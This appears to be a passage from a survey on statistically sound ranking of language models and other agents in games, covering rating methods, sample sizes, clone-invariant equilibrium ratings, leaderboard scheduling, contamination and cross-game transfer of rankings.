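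Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²))

where β is the size of the noise and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. With the standard settings, a five-point lead between two players who both have σ = 1 means finishing ahead about 80% of the time.

lechmazur, in *Elimination Game Benchmark*, uses TrueSkill for a game in which models form alliances and vote each other out, and lists every rating as μ ± σ. An alternative is to split each match into pairs. A six-player match has 15 pairs, but treating them as 15 separate games would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

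### How many games does a ranking need?

Suppose one player beats another 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the players are equal, a researcher needs

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

independent games. The number falls quickly as the gap grows:

| True win rate | Elo lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
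| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 75% | 191 | 29 |

That count assumes the two players meet directly. If each plays a common opponent instead, and one wins 55% of its games while the other wins 50%, the same test takes about 1,560 games per player, or four times as many games in total as a direct match. Using a fixed opponent makes results from different studies easier to connect, but it takes many more games to separate two similar models.

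Most benchmarks have far fewer games per comparison. Lin and colleagues played 20 matches per pair in each game of GAMEBoT, which is enough to detect that one agent is stronger if its true win rate is about 80%. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played 40 chess games per pair, which lowers that threshold to about 72%. GTBench used 50 matches per pair in each game, which lowers it to about 69%. In a Werewolf benchmark described by the news site The Decoder, each pair of models played ten games per role.

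*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins by getting voted out, and tests three models with the Jester's self-learning on or off. It reports 60 games, or ten per combination if they were evenly divided. The Jester won 60–70% of games and the Werewolves never more than 20%, a gap large enough to show up in a small sample. But six wins in ten games gives a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 88% for the win rate, so these games are weak evidence about which of the three models plays the Jester best.

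A full tournament can show more than the number of games per pair suggests, because a rating also uses results against shared opponents. Games between closely matched agents add the most information. Plomecka and colleagues explain that the statistical information from N games with win probability p is proportional to N × p × (1 − p). A game in which one side has a 95% chance of winning is therefore only about a fifth as informative as an even one. This is the main argument for devoting more of the budget to closely matched pairs.

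### When are two games independent?

All these calculations assume that the luck in each game is independent of the results of the others. Researchers often break this assumption, sometimes on purpose. In mirrored matches, for example, they replay the same deal with the seats swapped.

If the luck in one game has variance σ², the average of two unrelated games has variance σ²/2. In a mirrored pair it is

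σ²(1 − r) / 2

where r is the correlation between the luck that one player gets in the first game and the luck the other gets in the second. With r = 0.5, mirrored games are as precise as twice as many unrelated ones.

Plomecka and colleagues measured a smaller benefit. Taking the pairing into account made intervals about 12% narrower in a bargaining game and 10% narrower in poker, equivalent to playing 28% and 23% more games. It made almost no difference to the average interval across their ten games. Mirrored poker sessions use the same cards, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that the situations diverge once the players make different choices.

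Swapping seats also removes the advantage of going first, which can be large. In Dark Hex, where players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing their opponent's stones, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games on Kaggle, equivalent to an advantage of about 82 Elo points.

Other kinds of dependence make results look more certain than they are. In the poker study by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, players see the history of a 100-hand session, so a wrong idea about the opponent can affect dozens of hands. If results within a session had a correlation of 0.01, 20,000 hands would give only as much information as about 10,000 independent hands (20,000/(1 + 99 × 0.01)). The researchers account for this by resampling whole sessions when they calculate their intervals. Shadarevian and colleagues similarly keep both halves of a mirrored deal together, so their 40,412 matches count as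 20,206 units.

Two models that nearly always choose the same chess moves can repeat much of the same game, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues added a second version of their chess test that starts from 20 popular openings.

### Cycles and copies

More games can't fix a ranking if a single strength score per agent can't describe the results. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, Bradley–Terry gives all three agents the same strength and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every match. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, however many games the agents play.

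Suppose the pool gains an exact copy of B, which breaks even with the original and gets the same results against everyone else. There are now two agents that usually lose to A and usually beat C. The fitted ratings put A 35 Elo points above both copies of B and 70 above C, although C still beats A 70% of the time. With enough copies of B, A's lead over C would approach 294 points. A company that entered many similar versions of one model could affect a ranking this way without intending to.

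Copies cause this problem only because the players form a cycle. If the Bradley–Terry formula described every pair correctly, extra copies would leave the expected ratings unchanged. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested eight simulated agents and eight clones and found that a version of Elo was still among the better methods. But the simulation measured error against one true ranking, which favours Elo.

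It is hard to tell how common real cycles are among language models. The results of Shadarevian and colleagues contain a cycle: GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 0.02 chips per deal, GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.20, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by 0.05. But the last result isn't statistically significant, and three equal players would produce a cycle by chance a quarter of the time.

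*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses a more flexible model, which gives each language model several skills and each game its own demands. It also separates failures, such as timeouts and repeated invalid moves, from losses in valid games. Its data cover 57 language models, 30 games and about 38,000 matches, or roughly 44 appearances per language model in each game. The estimates for individual games must therefore rely heavily on patterns across the other games.

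### Ratings based on an equilibrium

Researchers have also proposed ratings that don't change when copies of an agent are added. The earliest of these for AI agents, Nash averaging, is based on a game in which two people each choose an agent to play for them. At equilibrium, each person chooses at random, with a set probability for each agent. An agent's rating is its average result against an opponent chosen with those probabilities.

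In the cycle above, the equilibrium assigns A, B and C a probability of one third each, so all three have the same rating. If B is copied, B and its copy split that third, and the ratings stay the same. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls this property clone invariance and extends it to games with many players and partly shared interests, where earlier extensions of Nash averaging didn't guarantee it.

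Duplicated test questions cause a similar problem. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who repeatedly released whichever new model would get the highest rating. With Elo ratings, the models specialized in the skills that the prompts tested most often, but with equilibrium ratings they stayed more varied. As nearly identical prompts were added to real data, the Elo ratings became more and more distorted, while the equilibrium ratings changed gradually. The same should apply to a suite that includes several similar board games.

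Liu, Gemp and colleagues treat evaluation as a game with three players. One chooses a prompt that separates the models, and the other two each choose a model to answer it. A model's rating is how much the first of the two model-choosing players would gain or lose by switching to that model from their equilibrium strategy. Such games can have many equilibria, so the method needs a rule for picking one. A common rule is to pick the equilibrium with maximum entropy, which spreads the players' choices most evenly. But ordinary entropy counts copies as separate options, so copies can again affect the ratings. The method therefore uses a measure of entropy that treats options with the same results as one.

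*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that Kaggle uses an equilibrium rating for Werewolf. Each game has two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer who investigates players and a Doctor who protects them, so a model's win rate depends on its teammates and the roles it gets. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues treat the evaluation as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a role, and they use the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium of that game. In a correlated equilibrium, the players can coordinate their choices, but no player gains by departing from the plan alone. How much adding copies of a model affects the ratings depends on how the calculation measures entropy.

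The rating also estimates each model's contribution in each role, which takes a lot of data. The study has about 31,500 games, so with ten models and evenly assigned roles, each model would have played the Seer about 3,150 times.

If one agent beats every other agent, the equilibrium in Nash averaging puts all its weight on that agent, and the others are rated only on their results against it. Two mid-level agents could then swap places because of a few games against the top agent, even if they had played each other hundreds of times. Elo uses all of those games, so it seems preferable when cycles are weak and the pool doesn't contain many copies of the same agent.

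### Kaggle's ten-game leaderboard

The study by Plomecka and colleagues is the largest published attempt to rank current models across games, with 39 models and 147,015 matches up to November 2026. Five of its games are board games without hidden information: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. Three are two-player games with hidden information: poker, Dark Hex and Bargaining. The other two, Word Association and the Coin Game, are played in teams of two, and the same model fills both places on a team.

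The ranking comes from one Bradley–Terry model fitted to all ten games, with every match reduced to a win, draw or loss. Poker has 29,932 matches and chess has 8,838, so pooling the results equally would give poker more than three times the weight of chess. Each result in a game with N matches therefore has a weight of 1/N, which gives every game the same total weight.

For the intervals, they resample the matches 500 times, keeping the number for each pair and seating order the same, and refit the ratings each time. These are the five leading models, with their places in three of the games:

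| Model | Overall Elo | 95% interval | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2–431.6 | 1st | 39th | 1st |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3–368.1 | 5th | 5th | 5th |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6–363.5 | 8th | 1st | 3rd |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1–320.8 | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |
| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5–290.1 | 9th | 12th | 2nd |

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of 63 points corresponds to winning about 59% of games against the runner-up. It came first in six of the nine games it played and second in two, but last in Dots and Boxes. Plomecka and colleagues don't explain the last-place result. The model used about 46,000 tokens per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model, so one possible cause is a technical problem such as an output limit.

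The data separate 693 of the 741 pairs of models but only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, so the broad order is much more reliable than most models' exact places. For example, second and third place are only five points apart.

Players with similar overall ratings can also have very different strengths. In the first release, which covered 23 models, Claude Opus 5 had 247.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243.3. Opus 5 won 54 and drew one of their 68 matches in the four board games other than chess. Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker matches.

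The top four models kept their places whichever single game the researchers left out. They also stayed in the top four under six of the seven tested ways of combining games. The exception gave each category of game equal weight, which reduced the influence of the five board games and moved GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

### How the scheduler saved matches

Playing every scheduled pair up to its limit would have taken 384,200 matches and about $3.81 million. A scheduler reduced this by 61.7%, to 147,015 matches and $1.44 million. It works on each game separately. After each batch of results, it fits a Bradley–Terry model and estimates its confidence q that the higher-rated model of a pair is really stronger. Up to q = 0.95, the pair keeps its full target. Above that, the share of the target it keeps is

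1 − [20(q − 0.95)]³

This is 78% at q = 0.98 and 49% at q = 0.99. The limit in most games was 40 matches per pair, which Plomecka and colleagues describe as an operational setting, not the result of a sample-size calculation. Pairs within 40 Elo points used 95.6% of their limit, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

They tested the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. Over 200 replays of the records in random order, the scheduler used 1,462 games on average and put 98.9% of pairs of models in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly gave 97.9%.

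The scheduler did worse at identifying the winner. The top two models were only 6.7 Elo points apart in the full tournament, with a 95% interval from −62 to 67. The scheduler reversed them in 77.5% of the replays, compared with 47.0% when games were spread evenly. Neither order is clearly wrong, since the full tournament couldn't separate the two models. But such frequent reversals suggest that the choice of which games to play can bias a close result.

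### What the intervals leave out

Plomecka and colleagues report several errors and limitations, including that their scheduler counted each team match four times, once for every pairing of opposing players. This made it underestimate the uncertainty in Word Association and the Coin Game, so it stopped too early. The saving in the other eight games was 61.9%. Across all ten, the researchers project that correct counting would have saved 58.9%, and the saving would have been at least 53.3% even if every team pair had played to its limit. The final ratings count each team match once.

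A more serious problem is that a single rating can't describe a model's strength in all ten games. On average, two models' ratings differ by 235 points in a single game but by only 92 on the combined scale. The combined rating therefore depends on the mix of close and lopsided matches a model plays. In a simulation that removed each model and added it back with the scheduler, the top three ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings. The scheduler had given these models a larger share of close matches, which pulled their ratings towards the middle. Replacing random results with expected ones hardly changed the outcome, so sampling noise wasn't the cause.

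This bias is several times larger than the published margins of error, which are about seven points either way. Those margins measure how much the ratings might change with different luck under the same schedule, but not how much a different schedule would change them.

They also don't cover changes to the harness. Between the first release and November, the researchers re-tested eight models with an updated harness, and all eight gained 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 45.6 to 146.9. To keep the scale steady, the researchers fixed the average rating of the 15 unchanged entries. Those entries each moved by at most 27 points, so the new harness probably accounts for most of the larger gains.

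Finally, some models didn't play all ten games. Only 28 played poker, and Gemini 4 Carbon wasn't one of them. This seems to matter less. Leaving out the 13 models that missed at least one game reversed the order of only 5 of the 325 pairs among the other 26.

### Chips or wins?

The scoring rule can change the ranking even with the same matches and the same kind of model. Shadarevian and colleagues ranked their twelve models by average chip margin, and then by wins and losses alone. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Counting wins favoured models that won often by small margins.

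The choice between chips and wins affected the ranking more than using fewer games usually did. When the researchers recalculated the chip ranking from random sets of five of their 50 games, its median correlation with the full ranking was 0.89. With 12 games, it was 0.94.

Chips are the fairer measure in this case, because the instructions told the models to maximize their expected chips.

Kaggle has used both kinds of score for poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rank models by their average winnings per hundred hands. The combined leaderboard of Plomecka and colleagues records only who won each 100-hand match, so winning by one chip counts as much as winning by thousands. In Bargaining, recording only wins, losses and draws changes what the game rewards. Players draw if a deal is equally good for both, and presumably also if they fail to agree and both get nothing. A model could score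 well by getting slightly more than its partner from poor deals, even if another model earned much more by finding deals that were good for both players.

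## Does a ranking carry over to other games and later models?

There is evidence that large differences between models in a game ranking carry over to other games and persist as models and software change, but much less evidence that small differences do. Comparisons across years are even harder because both the tests and the models change.

### How closely do games agree?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a ranking carries over to other games, using their twelve agents and ten board games. They left out each game in turn, ranked the agents by average score in the other nine, and compared that ranking with the one from the left-out game. On average, 83.9% of pairs of agents were in the same order in both rankings.

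They also report an average Kendall correlation of 0.664, which measures nearly the same thing. Without ties, this correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 83.9% of pairs in the same order would give 0.839 − 0.161 = 0.678. Their version also adjusts for ties.

The correlation with the other nine games ranged from 0.49 for Splendor to 0.86 for Carcassonne. Much of Splendor's disagreement with the other games could be noise rather than a sign that it rewards unusual skills. When the researchers randomly split its 48 matches into halves, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.18. Ark Nova's difference from the other games is more likely to be real. Rankings from its two halves had a correlation of 0.69, higher than its 0.60 with the other games, even though each half contains only 24 matches.

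Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether their ranking from 50 betting games carried over to less similar games. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares each model's place in two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two places and n is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation was 0.96 for ten new betting games, with predictions fixed before play, and 0.83 for ten card games without betting. The researchers then built six more varied games: three card games, a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. Each had a correlation between 0.66 and 0.88 with the original ranking. Averaging each model's strength over all six raised the correlation to 0.95.

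With ten models, a rank correlation of 0.95 means the squared differences in rank add up to 8. GPT-5.4 fell two places, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rose one, and Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V3.1 swapped places. The other five models kept their places.

LMArena, a general leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers, correlated at only 0.72 with the same combined results. The betting games still predicted the new results after the researchers allowed for the models' LMArena ranks, with a partial correlation of 0.90. This suggests the betting games measure something the votes miss, but the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00, so it's unclear how much.

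Ten models is a small sample for this comparison. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 for fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero, and the same calculation gives 0.33 for ten. A correlation of 0.95 is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the differences among the six games' correlations mean little.

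### Weak models make agreement look stronger

A wide range of ability among the models inflates all of these figures, because a very strong model will score higher than a very weak one in almost any game. In the board-game study, GPT-5.6-Sol in the OpenCode harness scored higher than Qwen3.7-Plus in all ten games. But GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen3.8-Max in Qwen Code had averages about five points apart, and each scored higher than the other in five games.

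Including only the six agents with the highest averages lowers the share of pairs in the right order from 83.9% to about 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same thing happens with the generated games. In the new board game, the correlation with the betting ranking is 0.79 for all ten models but −0.4 for the five strongest. Claude Fable 5.1, the lowest of those five in the betting ranking, came first, while GPT-5.4 fell from second to fifth. The negative correlation may well be due to chance, since the ten models played only 36 mirrored pairs of matches among them. But the 0.79 isn't evidence about which leading model is best. Averaging over all six games gives a correlation of 0.70 for the same five models.

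Shadarevian and colleagues also measured how much the models' strengths varied across the original 50 games. After correcting for noise, this variation was 34% as large as the variation in the models' overall strengths. Without Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest model, it was 65% as large. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports a related pattern for ordinary question sets: a small sample of questions more often agrees with the full test about which of two models is better when the models are further apart in performance.

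### What an average hides

GPT-5.6-Terra had a middling average of 50.2% across the ten board games, but it averaged 75.0% in Century, Brass: Birmingham and Ark Nova, and 36.8% in Azul, Harmonies and Carcassonne. Zhang and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so the 38-point gap probably overstates the real difference. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, which is about four times its standard error.

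Labeling the games as spatial or non-spatial wouldn't have revealed this. GPT-5.6-Terra averaged 51.0% in the six games where spatial planning is prominent and 49.0% in the other four, because the spatial group also includes Brass and Ark Nova. For someone choosing an agent for one game, results in that game, or at least in several similar games, are therefore a better guide than the average.

Some ranking reversals depend on which opponents a model faces. GPT-6 Astra led the overall ranking but had a strength of −0.95 chips in one small generated game. Its written reasoning shows that it worked out the equilibrium strategy, which includes occasional bluffs. Llama 3.3 70B called every time, and each bluff lost six chips. GPT-6 Astra's poor result in this game is within sampling noise, but the example shows how a model that reasons soundly can do badly against a particular group of players.

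### Do independent benchmarks agree?

In each study, one team built all the games and used the same basic setup for them. A stronger test would compare results from two game benchmarks built by different teams, with the same model versions tested on both. There doesn't seem to be a published study of this kind.

*LMGAME-BENCH* comes fairly close to testing whether a ranking carries over to other games. It compares eight models' ranks across 20 other benchmarks, but these include tests of factual knowledge, physics and mathematics. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) compares dialogue games with tests of particular cognitive abilities. For one game, the correlations range from −0.04 to 0.98, so there is little reason to assume that any two tests will rank models alike.

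It is hard to tell from published leaderboards whether a ranking carries over. Kaggle's ten-game leaderboard places Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6 Astra, while the betting games place GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1. The reversal could come from differences between the benchmarks, an improvement from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, or noise, since the two models' intervals overlap in the betting games.

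### Has the model seen the game before?

Contamination means that a test or its answers were in a model's training data. For a game, the data might include the rules, strategy advice or a complete solution. Knowing the rules of chess is hardly an unfair advantage, but a model that has memorized the published solution to Kuhn poker could score well without working anything out.

Researchers can test whether a model already knows a game by asking it about the game. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly recalled the rules of Kuhn poker but answered "I do not know" to all five questions about a game published after its training data ended. *OmniGameArena* (2026) describes a visual version of this test, in which a model shown screenshots from existing benchmarks could often name the games and describe how they worked.

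Recognition doesn't guarantee good play, though. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a study of adventure games, GPT-4o showed signs of prior knowledge or invented details in 3 of 10 questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in none, yet it played better.

Another approach is to vary how familiar a position is while keeping the rules the same. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used 500 positions of each of three kinds. The common positions each appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The unusual ones come from ten random moves by each side, and the scrambled ones have pieces scattered randomly over the board. These are the shares of answers that were illegal moves, with both models at their lowest reasoning setting:

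| Model | Common positions | Unusual positions | Scrambled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their best evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns, since the rules never change. This is persuasive for models that answer with little reasoning. But scrambled positions may be harder for other reasons. For example, a random arrangement can put the player whose turn it is in check, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. The researchers suggest that matching positions by number of pieces and legal moves would be a better test.

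Familiarity with poker doesn't seem to explain the results in the generated betting games. If strong models were winning by recognizing poker, their lead should be largest in the games most like it. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the lead grew as games became less similar to two well-known forms of poker, but that this relationship disappeared once they controlled for the games' complexity.

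### How researchers try to keep games new

*Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) describes TCG-Bench, a trading card game with public rules and software but 30 private cards. If the cards leak, the researchers can replace them without changing the rest of the game.

To show why this matters, they trained a small model on 2,000 examples from the game, mixed with 8,000 unrelated examples. Its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. That is a large gain from so few game examples, but the model may have learned general strategy or just how to format its moves, rather than memorizing anything. The experiment also had no comparison model trained only on the unrelated examples.

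Replacing the cards could also make old and new scores incomparable. Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the private cards and about 19% with a public set, against the same type of opponent. This difference casts doubt on the claim by Alrashed and colleagues that a swap would preserve comparisons over time. The private cards also aren't completely secret, because the prompt has to describe them and the model's provider receives the prompt.

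Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark called gg-bench in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*. They had OpenAI's o1 write the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games, at a cost of $1,162. They removed games that crashed or ran too long, then trained game-playing programs on the rest by having them play against themselves. They kept a game only if one version of its program beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the losing version as the language models' opponent. This left 126 games, each with an opponent known to be beatable.

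The best model, o1, won 36.3% of its games, compared with 8.9% for GPT-4o. o1 had also written the games, which might have given it an advantage, but DeepSeek-R1 won 32.5%, and the two models' intervals overlap.

A new game can also be equivalent to an old one. In one of gg-bench's games, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, and a player who can't move loses. This game is known as Dawson's chess, and mathematicians solved it decades ago. The solution could be in a model's training data, though the model might not identify the game.

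Generating new positions or words for a familiar game takes less work than generating new rules, but Alrashed and colleagues object that the best general strategy stays the same. Generating new rules, as Shadarevian and colleagues do, answers this objection better. General knowledge of betting still helps under the new rules, but the researchers want to measure how well it transfers.

New material also makes progress harder to track, since a score can rise because the test became easier. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, address this by numbering the versions of their benchmark, clembench. Each version has its own fixed set of game instances, and models are comparable only within a version. However, a fixed public set can enter the training data of later models.

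### When games become too easy

A game stops being useful for ranking strong models once they all play it almost perfectly. This is called saturation, and it can happen quickly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best models scored at least 90% against a random player, too high to separate them, so the researchers switched to a chess engine for those models. The strongest, o3 at its low reasoning setting, had an estimated rating of only about 758 Elo against the engine, which is still far from mastering chess.

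In the generated betting games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve exactly, leading models chose a move with no expected loss 98% of the time in the easiest third and 93% in the hardest. GPT-6 Astra chose such a move at least 98.6% of the time in every third, so it has little room to improve even on the harder solved games.

The researchers can restore the differences between models by generating more complex games. On their eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times the gap across all 50. Part of this comes from higher stakes, and adjusting for them lowers the ratio to 1.35. The order of the top six models is still unclear, even on these games.

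TCG-Bench makes the opponent stronger instead. The opponent simulates random continuations of each possible move, and raising the number of simulations from 1 to 1,000 lowered the models' average win rate from 35.8% to 2.5%. This keeps scores from saturating at the top, but models that lose nearly every game are also hard to tell apart.

### Comparing a 2024 paper with a 2026 paper

Comparing Connect Four results across years can be misleading. In the 2024 paper by Duan and colleagues, language models lost almost every match to a tree-search program. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, from August 2026, also used a tree-search opponent. Its three leading models lost after making an average of 10.3 moves, while perfect play by both sides would last at least 20 moves each. Someone who compared only these results might conclude that models hadn't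 improved in two years.

A model can improve a great deal and still lose every game to a strong search program. The 2026 models beat a random player in every game of Connect Four. They also played Nim optimally, a game in which the 2024 models lost almost every match to tree search. The researchers left the 2026 models out of the detailed analysis of Nim because the game was too easy for them.

Even if the Connect Four results had improved, differences between the 2024 and 2026 prompts, error rules or search programs could have been the cause. To isolate the improvement in the models, someone would have to run both years' models in the same setup.

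If a provider has withdrawn the old models, researchers can test only the 2026 models, and the old settings may not work with them. For example, Duan and colleagues chose their own sampling temperature, but some providers don't let users change it, and Alrashed and colleagues had to use the default in those cases.

In their chess experiment, Pleiss and colleagues avoided most of these problems by giving three generations of GPT models the same prompt and positions. GPT-3.5 gave illegal moves in 74.7% of positions, GPT-4o in 41.5% and GPT-5 in 33.8%. They conclude that progress is slowing.

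But that conclusion depends on running GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The researchers also used a chess engine to measure how much each answer worsened the player's position, counting an illegal move as a loss of ten pawns. Compared with GPT-4o, the average loss was 14% lower for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 76% lower with moderate reasoning. Longer reasoning is one of the main differences between newer and older models, so leaving it out hides much of the progress.

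### When the name stays the same

A model can also change without getting a new name. Zhang and colleagues list DeepSeek's model as "deepseek-v4-pro-0813", which identifies a dated version, but "gpt-5.6-sol" and "qwen3.8-max" have no date. If a provider updates the model behind an undated name, researchers who use that name again may unknowingly test a different version. Open-weight models can also behave differently under the same name, because companies that host the same weights can run them with different settings. Shadarevian and colleagues switched providers for three open-weight models between their tournament and their later tests.

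There is little direct evidence of how much silent updates affect game results. Shadarevian and colleagues replayed 542 tournament matches after correcting their rulebooks and game code. The models made the same decision 84–94% of the time, slightly less than the 88–97% when they answered an identical prompt twice. The result differed significantly in one of seven pairings, GPT-5.4 against GPT-6 Astra. The researchers suggest that the models may have changed since the tournament.

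This is weak evidence of an update, because the rules text and code had also changed, and because seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time.

Changes to the software are easier to detect, and their effects vary widely. Checks on the betting games found a bug that affected about 1% of matches. After the researchers fixed it and replayed the two affected games and two others with unclear auction rules, no model moved more than one place in the ranking. But on Kaggle, all eight models that played again with an updated harness gained more than the gap between many neighbouring models in the ranking.

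## Is there a standard environment that can host every kind of agent?

No existing environment hosts every kind of agent on equal terms. Several projects standardize part of the work, and one, MOSAIC, can put trained policies, language models and humans in the same game. But MOSAIC has no built-in support for search programs, and its developers haven't published any match results. Most researchers who want to compare different kinds of agent still have to write much of the software that connects them to the game.

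### What each kind of player needs

A trained policy, such as a neural network that learned a game by playing it many times, usually takes in an array of numbers and returns a number that identifies an action. A language model reads and writes text. A search program needs to copy the game state so it can try moves on the copy. A human needs a screen, a way to enter moves, and time to think.

A trained policy needs little input to play Kuhn poker. Hugging Face's *OpenSpiel Environment*, which adapts OpenSpiel games for training agents, gives it six numbers that encode its card and the betting so far, plus a list of legal actions. The prompt by Cipolina-Kun and colleagues puts the same facts into words. But text can cause problems that an array can't. Their sample prompt tells the model to reply only with 0 or 1, then tells it to reply only in a format with separate fields for its reasoning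 and its action.

The software that connects an agent to a game can also affect how much of the game's history the agent sees. OpenSpiel can describe a position as an observation, which may cover only the current situation, or as an information state, which includes everything the agent has seen so far. Each can be an array or text. The Farama Foundation's *DeepMind OpenSpiel* describes a converter that picks one of these four forms by a fixed order of preference, starting with the observation array. An agent that plays through the converter may therefore get less history than one that connects to OpenSpiel directly.

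Players can also have unequal information even when none of them sees anything hidden. *Game2Player* (2026) compares programs against vision-language models, which read the screen, on 50 games. The programs may receive exact positions, velocities and distances, but not hidden cards, the mines under unopened cells or the next random number. The models still have to estimate velocities that the programs receive exactly, so if a program wins, better measurements may be part of the reason.

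Search programs make secrets harder to protect, because an exact copy of the game state includes the other players' cards. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker has the Queen and faces a bet. In equilibrium, the first player bets with the King three times as often as with the Jack, so calling earns an average of

(1/4 × 2) − (3/4 × 2) = −1 chip

which is the same as folding. A search program that could see the first player's card would call only against the Jack, and would average

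(1/4 × 2) − (3/4 × 1) = −0.25 chips

The leak would be worth three quarters of a chip each time this situation came up. To prevent it, the environment has to replace the hidden cards in each copy with cards that fit what the player has seen.

When a game has simultaneous moves, an environment that collects them one at a time must hide the earlier moves until everyone has chosen. Some software supports these games only partly. Hugging Face's version of OpenSpiel, for example, supports them only when the outside agent takes the first seat.

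Time limits are harder to make fair. A trained policy may choose a move in milliseconds, while a language model or a human may take minutes. A chess environment can pause until the agent moves. Pausing a real-time game such as StarCraft removes part of the challenge, but letting it run may make it impossible for a language model to keep up.

Tools add another delay, because in the usual design everything stops until an action is finished. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for packaging benchmarks, gives the example of an agent that waits three seconds for a web search when it could be planning its next step. The paper proposes calls that let the agent keep working in the meantime. Most board games don't need this, but a negotiation might, if an agent runs a long calculation while the others keep talking.

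A time or cost limit can change what kind of agent is playing. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) describes five agents that combine fixed rules with calls to Claude. When Claude is unavailable, the call budget runs out or a proposed action is illegal, the agent makes a legal default move. With a smaller call budget, the program would choose more of the moves instead of Claude, and an environment that records only the final moves would not show the difference.

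The environment's designer also has to decide what players may remember between games. Researchers can freeze a trained policy and clear a language model's notes, but they can't make a human forget the last game. Players also start with different kinds of preparation. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), a study of how humans and language agents learn from repeated play, leaves out policies trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Such policies train extensively on one game, whereas language agents start with broad knowledge and play only a limited number of games. Leaving the policies out is sensible in a study of learning. A study of playing strength could include them, but it would have to report how much practice each player had.

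### What the existing layers standardize

Gymnasium, for single agents, and PettingZoo, for multiple agents, standardize the environment's interface. A program calls the function `reset` to start a game and `step` to submit an action and get back an observation, a reward and a signal if the game is over. Both libraries come from reinforcement learning, and researchers in that field remain their main users.

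Many later projects copied this pattern, including TextArena and *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for language models. But using the same function names doesn't make two environments compatible. The `step` function may take the number 1 in one environment and a sentence containing the word "bet" in another.

OpenSpiel also provides the games themselves, more than 70 of them, along with algorithms for playing them and tools for calculating measures such as exploitability. Its developers released a new version in January 2026. GTBench and Game Reasoning Arena run on it, Kaggle converts its positions into structured text for language models, and PyTorch's *OpenSpielEnv* connects it to a library for training policies. OpenSpiel therefore comes closest to a common set of game rules, although each project still adds its own interface between the games and the agents. The Farama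 Foundation warns that OpenSpiel doesn't support random seeds in all its games, so researchers can't always replay the same deal.

TextArena suits players who can read and write, including humans. Its online server matches them with opponents and calculates their ratings. *MINDGAMES* used TextArena, and Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their code for rejecting illegal moves on 145 of its games. A trained policy can join only if someone writes a program that turns each text into numbers and each number the policy chooses back into text.

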